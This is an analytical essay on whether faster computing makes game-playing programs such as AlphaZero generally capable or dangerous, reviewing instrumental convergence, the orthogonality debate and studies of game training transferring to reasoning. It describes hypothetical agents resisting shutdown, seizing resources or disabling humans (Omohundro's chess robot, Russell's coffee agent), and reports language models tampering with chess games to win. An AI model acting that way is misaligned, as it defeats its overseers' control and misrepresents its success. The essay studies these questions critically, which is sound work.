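The computer would have to become a thousand times faster about 800 times in a row to reach programs as long as a thousand letters of text, which is still very short for working software. Waiting longer for each action hardly helps, since a year of calculation on the original computer would raise the limit only from 40 bits to 65.

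The extra speed could instead be used to increase *t*, so that each program runs for a thousand times as many steps. That might be a better use, because a fairly short program can accomplish a lot if it can learn and has time to. But AIXItl would first have to find such a program among all the programs of the same length.

Universal search, which the mathematician Leonid Levin described in 1973, applies a similar idea to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. It runs all programs side by side, giving shorter ones a larger share of the time, and stops when one produces a correct answer. If a 30-bit program can solve the problem in a million steps, universal search needs about 2³⁰ times as many. That is about 10¹⁵ steps, which would take the computer in the table a thousandth of a second. If the shortest program that fast has 300 bits, the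 search needs about 10⁹⁶ steps.

Researchers have looked for ways to reduce the computation that general algorithms need. *From Grind to Grasp* mentions the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, which reuses programs it found for earlier tasks, and *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) describes stronger algorithms of the same family. Reusing earlier work can save an enormous amount of searching when tasks resemble one another, but the saving comes from knowing where to look rather than from a faster processor.

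### What an algorithm approaches without limit

A faster computer lets both AIXItl and a Go program do more calculation, but the extra calculation leads to different behaviour. A useful test is therefore to ask what an algorithm's behaviour would approach if its computer became faster without limit and nothing else changed.

| Algorithm | What it approaches with unlimited speed |
|---|---|
| A trained Go network without search | The same moves, sooner |
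| A Go network with search | Perfect play at Go |
| AIXItl with *l* and *t* fixed | The same actions, sooner |
| AIXItl with *l* and *t* rising with speed | The best actions of any program that it can prove reliable, in any computable environment |
| Universal search | A solution to any problem that some program can solve and check |
| A simulation of Einstein | Whatever Einstein would eventually have thought |

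The two rows for AIXItl show that speed alone is not always enough, even for these algorithms. With fixed limits, AIXItl runs the same programs and chooses the same actions on a faster computer. It becomes more capable only if its designers have programmed it to raise those limits as more computing power becomes available. That instruction is easy to write, and universal search has it built in, since it keeps trying longer programs for as long as it runs.

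The table shows what each algorithm could do with unlimited speed, but not how quickly it improves as speed increases. A Go program with unlimited search would stop falling for the ring attack because it would examine every possible continuation, but even the largest search that Wang and colleagues tried was far from enough. AIXItl could ultimately do much more than a Go program, but it improves far more slowly, since each thousandfold increase in speed lets it search programs only ten bits longer.

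The test is most informative in practice when it shows that an algorithm's limit is low. If the limit is perfect Go, no future computer will make the algorithm capable of strategy outside the game, so there is no need to predict how fast computers will become. If the limit is general competence, the next step is to work out how much computation the algorithm would need to reach it. For AIXItl the amount is prohibitive, but it may be much lower for an algorithm that already has good ways of narrowing its search across many subjects, as human scientists do.

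Unlimited speed would not supply missing observations either. AIXItl can choose well only if its inputs contain the relevant information, and universal search needs a way to check its answers. A computer can check the factors of a number by multiplying them, but checking a plan for reorganising an economy would require carrying it out, or at least building a simulation that people had good reason to trust.

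## Whether a goal in Go leads to plans for the world

If a Go program only ever chooses moves, extra speed can at most make its play perfect. According to a well-known argument, a capable enough program with the goal of winning would also seek electricity, money and freedom from interference, because these help it win more games.

### Omohundro's chess robot

In a March 2008 conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted that even a chess-playing robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He said it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

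Nobody would have to program the robot to value its own survival. Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that tries to take the actions in the world most likely to accomplish its goal. He describes the goal with a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers over the action's possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and a rational system takes the action with the highest expected utility.

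Suppose the robot's utility is the number of games it wins. It expects to win 1,000 more if it keeps running, but it estimates a 50 per cent chance that its owner will unplug it tonight. If it does nothing, its expected utility is 0.5 × 1,000, or 500. If guarding the plug is certain to work but takes up the time for ten wins, guarding has an expected utility of 990, so the robot guards the plug.

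Omohundro also explains why a system might come to reason like this. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in circles and never end up better off. Rivals can exploit such inconsistencies, so markets and evolution tend to remove them, but only those that a rival has found. He expects that a system able to inspect and rewrite itself will remove the rest, and so end up maximising expected utility.

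*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) takes the example further. The robot could use more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would also resist an owner who tried to make it play draughts, because it would then play less chess. If it believed that the owner would keep trying to unplug it, it would have a reason to stop the owner permanently, since its utility function counts chess games and gives no weight to murder. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew can explain the core of this reasoning to friends. A robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play once somebody has turned it off.

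### Instrumental convergence

An instrumental goal is a goal that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another. Instrumental convergence is the idea that a few instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue them. Bostrom gave the standard statement of this idea in a 2012 paper.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's statement combines the claim that certain things would make a wide range of goals easier to reach with the claim that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue them. The second claim does not follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. For a global catastrophe,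 agents would also have to pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control. The bank-robbery objection doesn't apply to Omohundro's robot, but only because its designers gave it a single goal and nothing to weigh against it.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the idea. He shows that power is useful to most agents that maximise expected utility and have randomly chosen preferences over outcomes. But he also proves that no convergent goal can rank all the options an agent might face, so it is often impossible to predict what an agent will do without knowing what it wants. Predictions based on convergent goals are more reliable for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

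Alexander Turner and colleagues proved the best-known theorem on the subject in 2021. Their agent moves between states that carry different rewards, and shutdown is a state it can never leave. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can settle permanently in any one of five states, four in which it is running and one in which it is off. If the states are randomly assigned five different rewards, the off state gets the largest only one time in five, so the best plan avoids shutdown the other four times.

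Thorstad objects that the result depends on how the designer divides the world into states. A designer could replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. The same state-counting argument then implies that most agents would choose to enter Dreamland. If that seems absurd, because counting sheep forever is much like being off, then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent would do.

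Counting states can't show that an agent will avoid shutdown unless shutdown is one of the states. In the problem that AlphaZero solves, the states are Go positions, and none of them represents the computer being off. Instrumental convergence does apply within the game. Almost any plan on the board goes better if a player's stones are hard to capture and have room to expand. Strong programs play accordingly, but the resources they gain this way are points on the board.

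### The coffee problem

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a record of an online argument between researchers in September 2019, includes an even smaller example. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, describes an agent whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A simulated human might switch the agent off, and the agent can press a button to switch off the human. Russell points out that the best solution includes pressing the button, however small the risk of being switched off, although nobody gave the agent any hatred or survival instinct.

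If the coffee is worth 1 and the human has a 1 per cent chance of intervening, the agent expects 0.99 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. This assumes that pressing the button doesn't reduce the coffee's value. If the delay from pressing it made the coffee worth 2 per cent less, the agent would do better to leave the button alone.

Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, replied that people would have to be remarkably stupid to give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. He added that the agent would have no reason to protect itself after delivering the coffee. The neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that killing people would rarely be the best plan, partly because they might retaliate. Russell answered that he had only stated what follows from the problem as he defined it, and that people already build powerful systems with badly chosen goals.

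The outcome therefore depends on what Russell put into the problem. If he removes the button, the agent can't press it. If he keeps the button but removes the danger of shutdown from the agent's model, the agent expects 1 either way and has no reason to press it. In each version, a faster computer would find the same answer sooner.

*Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, by Alex Turner, who worked on the 2021 theorem, criticises both sides for not first fixing an environment that represents the real world and the range of goals an agent might have. Turner thinks they should then have debated how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy. This exercise is short for a Go program because its designers have already fixed its environment, which contains only the game.

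### Five premises

The argument that a system built to win games would also try to stop people from unplugging it depends on five premises about the system. Omohundro defines his robot so that it satisfies the first four, and the table compares it with AlphaZero.

| Premise | Omohundro's robot | AlphaZero | Effect of a faster computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its goal refers to the world | Yes, to games actually won | No, only to values computed on board positions | None |
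| It has a world model that includes itself | Yes, including the plug | No, only the rules and the stones | None |
| It has actions beyond legal moves | Yes, such as hiring tutors | No, only 361 points and a pass | None |
| It searches for plans over that world model | Yes | No, it searches over Go positions | More Go positions |
| It is capable enough to succeed | Assumed | Only at Go | Could help if the other premises held |

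Omohundro says that a chess robot will probably contain a register that counts its wins. If its utility is the number in that register, it can raise the number without playing any chess. To prevent this, he says, designers should define the utility by what they want to happen in the world. AlphaZero's search compares expected results between −1 and +1, which it computes from positions on the board, so it has neither kind of goal. No calculation in the program treats being unplugged in the middle of a game as a loss, and AlphaZero has no numbers corresponding to the 500 and 990 that the robot could compare.

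AlphaZero also could not predict the unplugging, because its input describes only the stones and whose turn it is. Müller and Cannon note that a chess program lacks information even about its own workings. To protect its plug for the sake of future wins, a system has to represent that it runs on a machine, that the machine needs power, and that it will win no games without power.

Limiting a system to legal moves is a weaker barrier than it looks, because those moves have effects beyond the board. For example, a spectacular win might persuade a company to buy its program a bigger computer, and a system that understood this could choose its moves to impress the company. AlphaZero does not estimate how its moves affect companies, so it would not have planned to get a bigger computer even if a win led to one.

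AlphaZero searches for plans, and searching a tree of possible futures is not specific to Go. With a good enough model of an office, its staff and its power supply, a similar procedure might find that guarding the plug leads to more wins. But more calculations per second would not provide that model, which somebody would have to build or train, or a way to evaluate what happens in an office.

Speed could affect whether a plan succeeds. A robot that already satisfied the other premises could compare more plans before its owner reached the plug, and might find one that a slower robot would miss. AlphaZero has no such plan for speed to improve. The argument requires all five premises, so even unlimited capability at carrying out plans would not make it sound while the others are false.

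In his talk, Omohundro argues that almost every sufficiently powerful system, including all those discussed at the conference, will converge on the same rational design through learning and self-improvement. If so, perhaps a chess program could improve itself until it met the missing premises. But rewriting its own software is an action in the world. To choose that action, the program would already need a model that included itself, so that it could predict that the new version would win more games. Omohundro assumes something similar, that the system can to some degree predict and reason about what its actions will lead to. Training changes AlphaZero, but the program does not choose among possible redesigns.

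### Goals outside the search space

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a 2018 post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, rejects the chess example on more general grounds. It argues that a chess program has no goals of its own. People define the space of possibilities that the program searches and the procedure for searching it, and the goal of winning is theirs. The post accepts that designers may still find it useful to talk as if the program had a goal, but argues that this goal has a meaning only within the search space for which people defined it. It concludes that more computing power cannot, by definition, make a chess program pursue its goal by means outside chess.

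For AlphaZero this seems correct, and it agrees with the table. It needs some care as a claim about programs in general, because designers don't always know what their search space contains. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, mentions video-game systems that collected points in unintended ways, such as going round in circles forever. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. The designers had not foreseen these behaviors, but the games already allowed them. None of the systems had to leave its search space, so faster search might well have found more such exploits without leading beyond the game.

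The Utrecht post also considers a chess program that can choose among actions other than chess moves. Such a program may well find the tactics that Omohundro fears, but the post calls this begging the question, because widening the search space assumes what the argument was supposed to show. For example, if people taught chess to a military drone that could already identify and kill combatants, it would be no surprise if the drone killed its opponent.

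The drone is a good argument against the idea that skill at chess is what makes a machine dangerous, but it gives no reason to think that machines with wide search spaces are safe. People have strong reasons to build such machines, since a system that can only play chess is not much use. The author doubts that anyone could describe the most general search space, the one that human intelligence would explore, because it would be infinite in so many ways. AIXI has such a space on paper but would need an impossible amount of computation. A system can become dangerous with a less general space, and the drone's was wide enough for that.

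### Moving between frames

Müller and Cannon say that Omohundro's chess computer becomes dangerous when it steps outside the frame of chess, meaning the set of things it treats as relevant to its problem. Their paper is mainly about what kind of intelligence could take that step.

They distinguish two kinds of intelligence. Instrumental intelligence is the ability to find good means to a given goal. General intelligence is the human kind, which they think includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them. They think the usual argument for existential risk from AI needs both. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, which they find plausible only for general intelligence. The other is the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which they accept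 only for instrumental intelligence. If "intelligence" means something different in each premise, the conclusion does not follow.

People often change frames. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win. The adult may also stop playing because something more important has come up. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier's problem throughout the battle is how to carry out orders and stay alive. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the situation changes, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Both are solving problems, but that description leaves out the ability to redefine the problem, which only the general needs.

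They then imagine "AlphaGo+++", a massively improved AlphaGo with superhuman instrumental intelligence. Those who worry about such a system suppose it can realise that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, that it cannot win once somebody has turned it off, and that dominating the world or killing all humans would improve its chances. These people also suppose that it cannot have other thoughts, such as that it is responsible for its actions, that it should avoid stabbing people because stabbing hurts them, that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that some things matter more than Go.

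Müller and Cannon consider this dividing line arbitrary. They see no reason for a system with a narrow frame to think about banks. They also see no reason why a system whose frame is wide enough to include banks, bribery and world domination would not ask whether winning at Go is worth all this. They allow that there may be a continuum from strictly instrumental intelligence, through systems that can widen their frames somewhat, to unlimited reflection on goals, but they doubt that any system on it would be general enough to threaten humanity yet unable to question its goal.

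They consider two possible repairs. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so a system has nothing to discover by reflecting on its goal. They reply that the people who warn about AI have neither stated nor defended this assumption. The second is that a system could understand that its goal was wrong and still not be moved to change it, as happens to people with weak wills. They accept that this is possible but think it raises difficult questions, including whether a superintelligence with no motivation would be dangerous.

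### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that instrumental intelligence is the only kind the argument needs. A superintelligence could, by definition, reflect on its goals, and would very probably reflect on its instrumental ones. How often it would examine its final goal is an open question, but Häggström expects it to change that goal only rarely, because it would judge any new goal by the one it already holds.

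If a system's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and someone suggests that it preserve ecosystems instead, it will compare how many paperclips each goal would lead to, and will usually keep the one it has. Häggström describes an exception. A more powerful AI captures the system and threatens to destroy it, along with any paperclips it comes across, but offers to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the system adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. The system works out that accepting leads to more paperclips and rewrites its goal, so its original goal still motivated the change. Häggström concludes that it makes sense to regard all intelligence as instrumental until someone produces a clear counterexample.

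He answers the complaint about AlphaGo+++ by separating two senses of "accessible". A thought is weakly accessible if the system can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the system can also conclude that it is. All the thoughts on the list are weakly accessible to a superintelligence, since people can consider them. That doesn't make them strongly accessible, because a more intelligent system should be less likely to reach false conclusions. For example, the thought that the moon is made of green cheese becomes less accessible in this sense as intelligence increases.

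The claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, is false for a system whose utility is the number of Go games it wins. Holding other things equal means holding that number fixed, so the killing has a utility of exactly zero. The system might reject the claim because it is intelligent enough to recognize that it is false. If "negative utility" instead means more suffering in the world, the system can accept the claim and still act the same way, because its goal gives no weight to suffering.

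Häggström admits that this reasoning could fail if there are objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and if knowing them compels it to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. He adds that the combination would lower the probability of catastrophe, but not to zero, because nobody can be sure that it is true or that the true morality favours human survival.

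Dung doubts that even this would help. In a survey of philosophers, about 41 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the view that a sincere moral judgement brings some motivation with it. But some people, perhaps including some psychopaths, understand morality very well and don't care about it. Philosophers who hold this view say that such people are not making genuine moral judgements. They could say the same of a machine that declares killing wrong and then kills everyone, but the machine would be just as dangerous.

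Readers raised further objections in online discussions of the paper. One suggested imagining a person who believes that everyone around them is an unconscious simulation, and that the real human race is in prison and will be tortured forever unless White wins a certain game of Go. This person would bribe the opponent, fight to stay alive and seize as much power as possible. They could understand every thought on the inaccessible list but would find most of them beside the point. The example is useful because the person has ordinary human intelligence and as wide a frame as anyone's, and only the stakes are unusual. However, it still relies on ordinary human morality, since the person is trying to save billions of people.

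Another reader said that an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist could both become much more intelligent without switching sides, because their loyalties came from an accident of birth, not from a mistake in reasoning. The same reader suggested that someone can be good at moving between frames without being morally mature, since a clever person can use that skill to find the best case for what they already believe.

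These replies make it hard to accept that a broadly intelligent system would necessarily correct a harmful goal, but they don't establish that a real general system would have a fixed final goal. Häggström himself doubts that people have final goals, and attributes much of their flexibility to confusion about what they want. A general system that learned from human writing might have some of the same flexibility, so whether it would revise its goals remains open.

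The argument from speed does not depend on how that dispute ends, because both sides treat the ability to think beyond the board as something more than skill at Go. Häggström defends the coherence of a superintelligence that happens to care about Go and has every ability that people have. He gets those abilities from the definition of superintelligence and does not claim that they would develop from skill at the game. Müller and Cannon ask how an instrumental intelligence would even begin to consider other environments. To plan to rob a bank and bribe the opponent, a system would have to know that the opponent is a person, that people accept bribes, that banks hold money, and that a game can be won without better play. KataGo's input does not even indicate that its opponent is human.

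### When the player is a general system

Language models already have much of that knowledge when they start a game. Thorstad thinks this knowledge could make them safer than the simple maximisers in the standard examples. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But an answer to a hypothetical question is limited evidence of what a model will do when it can take a shortcut to complete a task.

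In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues gave each model access to a computer and told it to win at chess against Stockfish, a far stronger player. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in about 37 per cent of its games, and won that way in about 6 per cent. DeepSeek's R1 tried to tamper in a little over 10 per cent. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did less step-by-step reasoning, tampered only after the researchers told them ordinary play would not work.

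These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and what they did was far less extreme than robbing a bank. But they did go beyond playing chess moves to try to win, as Omohundro predicted for his robot. They were general systems that had learned about computers as well as chess, and the researchers had given them actions other than chess moves. Stockfish was much faster and better at chess but only ever chose moves, so speed and skill at chess do not explain the difference.

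## Whether skill at games spreads to other tasks

The language models that tampered with their chess games had learned chess along with many other things. DeepMind first used AlphaZero on board games and later applied its methods to video games, algebra and formal proof. This could suggest that skill at games spreads to other subjects, and that a faster program's skill would spread further.

### One method, a new system each time

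A general method is a procedure that people can apply to many tasks, whereas a general system can do many tasks itself. AlphaZero's algorithm is a general method, but it produced a separate network for each game, and the network trained on Go cannot play chess.

AlphaZero needs a game's rules to search, because it has to work out which position follows each move. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) instead learns to predict the results of moves. One part of its network turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers. A second part takes those numbers and a possible action, and predicts the numbers for the next moment and any points gained. A third part estimates which actions are promising and how the game will end. Training adjusts all three until their predictions fit what happens in play, and the program then searches through its own predictions. MuZero played the three board games at least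 as well as AlphaZero and also learned 57 Atari video games.

MuZero shows that a game program can learn a model of its environment without a programmer writing one. But it learns only from the observations and scores it receives, so in Go it learns how stones behave. DeepMind trained it from scratch for each game, and the game software still supplied the legal moves and the result.

For AlphaTensor (2022), researchers had to turn a mathematical problem into a game. Multiplying two 4 by 4 grids of numbers in the usual way takes 64 multiplications, and a method Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. The researchers represented the task as a three-dimensional block of numbers, and each move subtracted a simpler block from it. Any series of moves that leaves only zeros gives a correct way to multiply the grids, with one multiplication per move. AlphaTensor lost a point for every move, which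 favored short solutions. It found one with 47 multiplications that works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

AlphaProof (2024) treats a mathematical proof as a game in which each step is a move and a program called Lean checks whether the step is valid. DeepMind started with a language model, had another model translate about a million problems into Lean's formal language, and trained AlphaProof by trial and error on the translated problems. It solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them by hand. It needed up to three days for a problem, so a faster computer would have helped.

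| System | Environment that people supplied | Score | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The rules of three board games | Win, draw or loss | Separate for each game |
| MuZero | Software for board games and Atari games | Result or points | Separate for each game |
| AlphaTensor | Matrix multiplication rewritten as a game | A penalty for each multiplication | New, partly on artificial examples |
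| AlphaProof | A proof checker and a large stock of problems | Whether the checker accepts the proof | New, starting from a language model |

All four projects also used a lot of computing power, which some researchers consider the more important ingredient. Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. In a 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson", he argued that the biggest advances in AI came from large amounts of computation and little built-in knowledge, as The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* explains. This is a good historical argument for investing in speed, but it concerns methods that people kept applying to new problems. If DeepMind had spent AlphaTensor's computing power on AlphaZero's Go network, it would have got a stronger Go player and no new way of multiplying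 matrices.

### One reward in a rich environment

Sutton also co-wrote *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), the best-known argument that maximising a single reward in a sufficiently complex environment could produce most or all of the abilities associated with intelligence. Its lead author, David Silver, had led the AlphaGo project.

"Reward is Enough" gives the example of a squirrel whose only aim is to avoid hunger. It has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about the location. Even with a trivial reward, such as a point for every round pebble it collects, an agent might need to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent new tools and eventually set up a pebble-collecting corporation. Similarly, the trivial goal of Omohundro's chess robot leads it to tutors, banks and computers.

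Their evidence includes Go, where earlier researchers had worked on openings, shape, tactics and endgames separately, with a different technique for each. AlphaZero, rewarded only for the final result, learned all of these together, along with skills nobody had formalised, such as balancing influence against territory. In chess, the same method produced different skills, such as using each piece's mobility well.

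The reward in Go is about as simple as the reward for collecting pebbles, so the large difference in what the two agents might learn must come from their environments. Silver and colleagues call Go a "simple environment" and expect wider abilities only in richer ones. They argue that an agent that keeps improving must eventually acquire any ability its environment repeatedly requires. Go requires a lot of judgement about stones, but no game in AlphaZero's training depended on understanding a sentence, a bank or a power supply. Even if their hypothesis is completely correct, it gives no reason to expect a faster Go program to learn about these things.

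Speed matters more in the rich environments that Silver and colleagues have in mind, because the world carries on while an agent thinks. Their example is a lion attacking an animal that is still deciding whether to run. A faster agent would lose less time, but it would still need experience of lions, and Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent needs.

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls the hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless, and complains that the paper repeats its claim instead of supporting it with specific evidence. His criticism has some merit. The paper defines a good agent as one that succeeds in maximising reward, perhaps using algorithms that nobody has discovered yet. Such an agent would plausibly develop whatever abilities success requires, but the definition leaves out how to build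 it, which is the difficult part. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object instead to compressing everything an agent should care about into one number. They argue for several rewards, partly because they think an agent with only one is more likely to behave unsafely. Go remains a limited environment whether or not these objections hold.

Silver and Sutton later applied the idea to language models in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They credit these models with impressive generality, gained from training on enormous amounts of human writing. They expect the next generation of agents to become superhuman by learning mainly from their own experience. They want these agents not only to exchange text with people but also to act in their surroundings over long periods and receive rewards based on real consequences.

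Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that it was worth $5 billion by September 2026 and intends to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, its investors Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that would discover everything from basic movement to major intellectual breakthroughs without first imitating human data. They have an interest in the company's success, and this is still a plan. The plan also involves much more than speed, because the system would learn "in a world built to teach it".

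Building such a world may be the hardest part. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton now argues that the real world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. He calls this the "big world hypothesis" and concludes that agents must keep learning after training. A Go board leaves out nearly everything in the real world, and if Sutton is right, even a very rich artificial world would leave out things that matter.

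### Language models that practise on simple games

Skill at games sometimes spreads to other tasks when the player is a language model. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained several small models on noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker, and a negotiation game about trading resources. Each model played against itself, writing out its reasoning before each move, and was rewarded only for the result. The models received no training on mathematics during this stage. Liu and colleagues tested them before and after it on eight benchmarks, six of mathematics and two of more general knowledge and reasoning.

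| Starting model | Average score before | After self-play | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 44.5% | 10.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 49.6% | 10.1 points |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 33.8% | 8.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.9% | 2.0 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 61.8% | 1.4 points |

To find out what had carried over from games to mathematics, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 solutions to mathematical problems. Late in training, the models worked through separate cases in 72 per cent of games and 71 per cent of solutions. They calculated expected values in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of solutions, perhaps because fewer mathematical problems require it.

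Winning more games was not enough to produce these gains. Training against random opponents did not improve reasoning. A model trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5 per cent, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play. Liu and colleagues think the model had learned to exploit that opponent's habits.

*Stratagem* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such failures. A model can win at poker by learning that a king beats a queen, which is useless elsewhere, or by listing the possible cases and calculating the expected value of each, which is useful in many subjects. A reward for winning does not distinguish between the two. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 grade the reasoning in a sample of the games, with higher grades for reasoning that was abstract and developed from turn to turn.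 They gave the other games the average grade, then put more weight on games with higher grades during training.

Feng and colleagues' model improved from 10 to 20 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition with only 30 questions, or from three correct answers to six. They also reran the original SPIRAL method, and the model trained with it scored 45 per cent on another competition, below the untrained model's 50. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4 to 61.6 per cent on the same competition, averaged over 32 attempts at each question. Results on such small tests can evidently vary a good deal between experiments.

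In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) came closest to transferring skill from a program like AlphaZero. They trained MuZero-style networks on board games and recorded their searches, including the preferred move, a plausible alternative and the opponent's likely reply. They turned these records into written explanations and trained a language model on them. The language model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6 per cent, and its win rate in kinds of games it had not trained on rose from 15 to 45 per cent. But the game networks still only chose moves. The improvement in mathematics appeared in the language model, which could already read mathematical problems.

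### What the models could do already

In the SPIRAL results, the three models that gained most were base models, which have learned to continue text but have had little training in following instructions or reasoning at length. The two models that already had such training gained 2 points or less. Training on games may therefore have brought out abilities that ordinary training also brings out. Qwen3-4B-Base initially did worse at noughts and crosses than a player choosing moves at random, so some of its later improvement may have come from learning to follow the rules and answer in the right format.

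*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more of these possibilities. It used a language model to create 26 games in addition to SPIRAL's three. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, played the games against itself, and smaller models learned to imitate its written reasoning and moves. For comparison, Li and colleagues trained other copies of the smaller models on SPIRAL's games alone, on reasoning problems unrelated to games, or on game records without the reasoning. The table shows average scores on 13 benchmarks for two of the four models they tested.

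| What the small model imitated | Qwen3-4B-Base | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting model) | 45.5% | 43.1% |
| Game moves without the reasoning | 28.8% | 8.4% |
| Reasoning about SPIRAL's three games | 60.6% | 42.7% |
| Reasoning about the wider set of games | 62.5% | 47.9% |
| Reasoning about problems other than games | 60.8% | 53.7% |

Both models got much worse at mathematics when they learned which moves to play without the reasoning behind them. That training also taught them to answer without thinking, which would hurt their mathematics in any case, so the result doesn't show that skill at the games is harmful. But it does show that the gains depended on the written reasoning. Learning from reasoning about SPIRAL's games helped Qwen3-4B-Base almost exactly as much as learning from reasoning about other problems, so the games themselves may have contributed little.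 Mistral-Nemo did slightly worse after learning from those three games, and improved most when its training included no games.

Imitating a larger model added 17 points to Qwen3-4B-Base's score. Self-play came afterwards and raised the score only from 62.5 to 64.9 per cent, about a seventh of the earlier gain. The larger model had learned much of its reasoning from human writing long before it played these games.

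*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes small language models that first learned from human chess games and then practised on chess puzzles with a reward for correct answers. Models that had learned more before the practice improved faster during it and reached higher scores. The same pattern appeared with a model trained on mathematics. *GIFT* (2026) gives a single example of how limited the improvement can be. A model chose the right strategy for a problem about a quadratic equation but calculated 16 − 11 as 3. After training on simple games, it used the same strategy and subtracted correctly.

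General language skills also did not transfer easily to chess. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, trained small general-purpose language models on chess puzzles. A separate chess network, which could solve 95 per cent of the puzzles, scored their moves. The models stopped improving when they could solve 25 to 30 per cent, while a good club player solves about two-thirds. Training on 1,000 worked examples from OpenAI's o3 did not help. When Hwang and colleagues gave the original models a position and up to five moves, none ever wrote down the resulting position correctly.

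Hwang and colleagues suspect that trial and error mainly strengthens what a model has already learned and cannot supply missing basic knowledge. This is too strong as a general rule, since AlphaZero learned chess by trial and error, starting from random play. But AlphaZero had the rules built in and played tens of millions of games, while Hwang's models practised on about 19,000 positions. A faster computer could make much longer training practical, and that might well have taught these models chess, but it would have done so because they were training on chess positions.

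Training on games can also make a model worse at other tasks. In *Play to Generalize*, a 2025 study, a model that learned the video game Snake by trial and error improved at mathematics. When the same model instead learned to copy recorded play, its scores fell by 9.7 per cent in mathematics and 12.7 per cent in geometry. In the SPIRAL experiments, copying 25,000 recorded games lowered the DeepSeek model's average from 60.4 to 58.3 per cent.

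### What speed does not supply

All of these researchers could have used faster computers to run more games, but Liu and colleagues found that the gains levelled off after extended training. Li and colleagues tested this more directly by varying the number of game records and the number of kinds of game separately. With all 29 kinds included, the average score rose from 57.0 to 62.3 per cent as the number of records grew to about 1,000, and then stayed flat. When they kept the number of records fixed and increased the kinds of game from four to 23, the average rose from 59.1 to 63.5 per cent.

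A faster computer can produce more records of the same games, but someone has to create new kinds of games. The content of the new games also mattered. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the new games' advantage over SPIRAL's was mainly in mathematics, which Li and colleagues attribute to betting and negotiation games that required more arithmetic than the originals.

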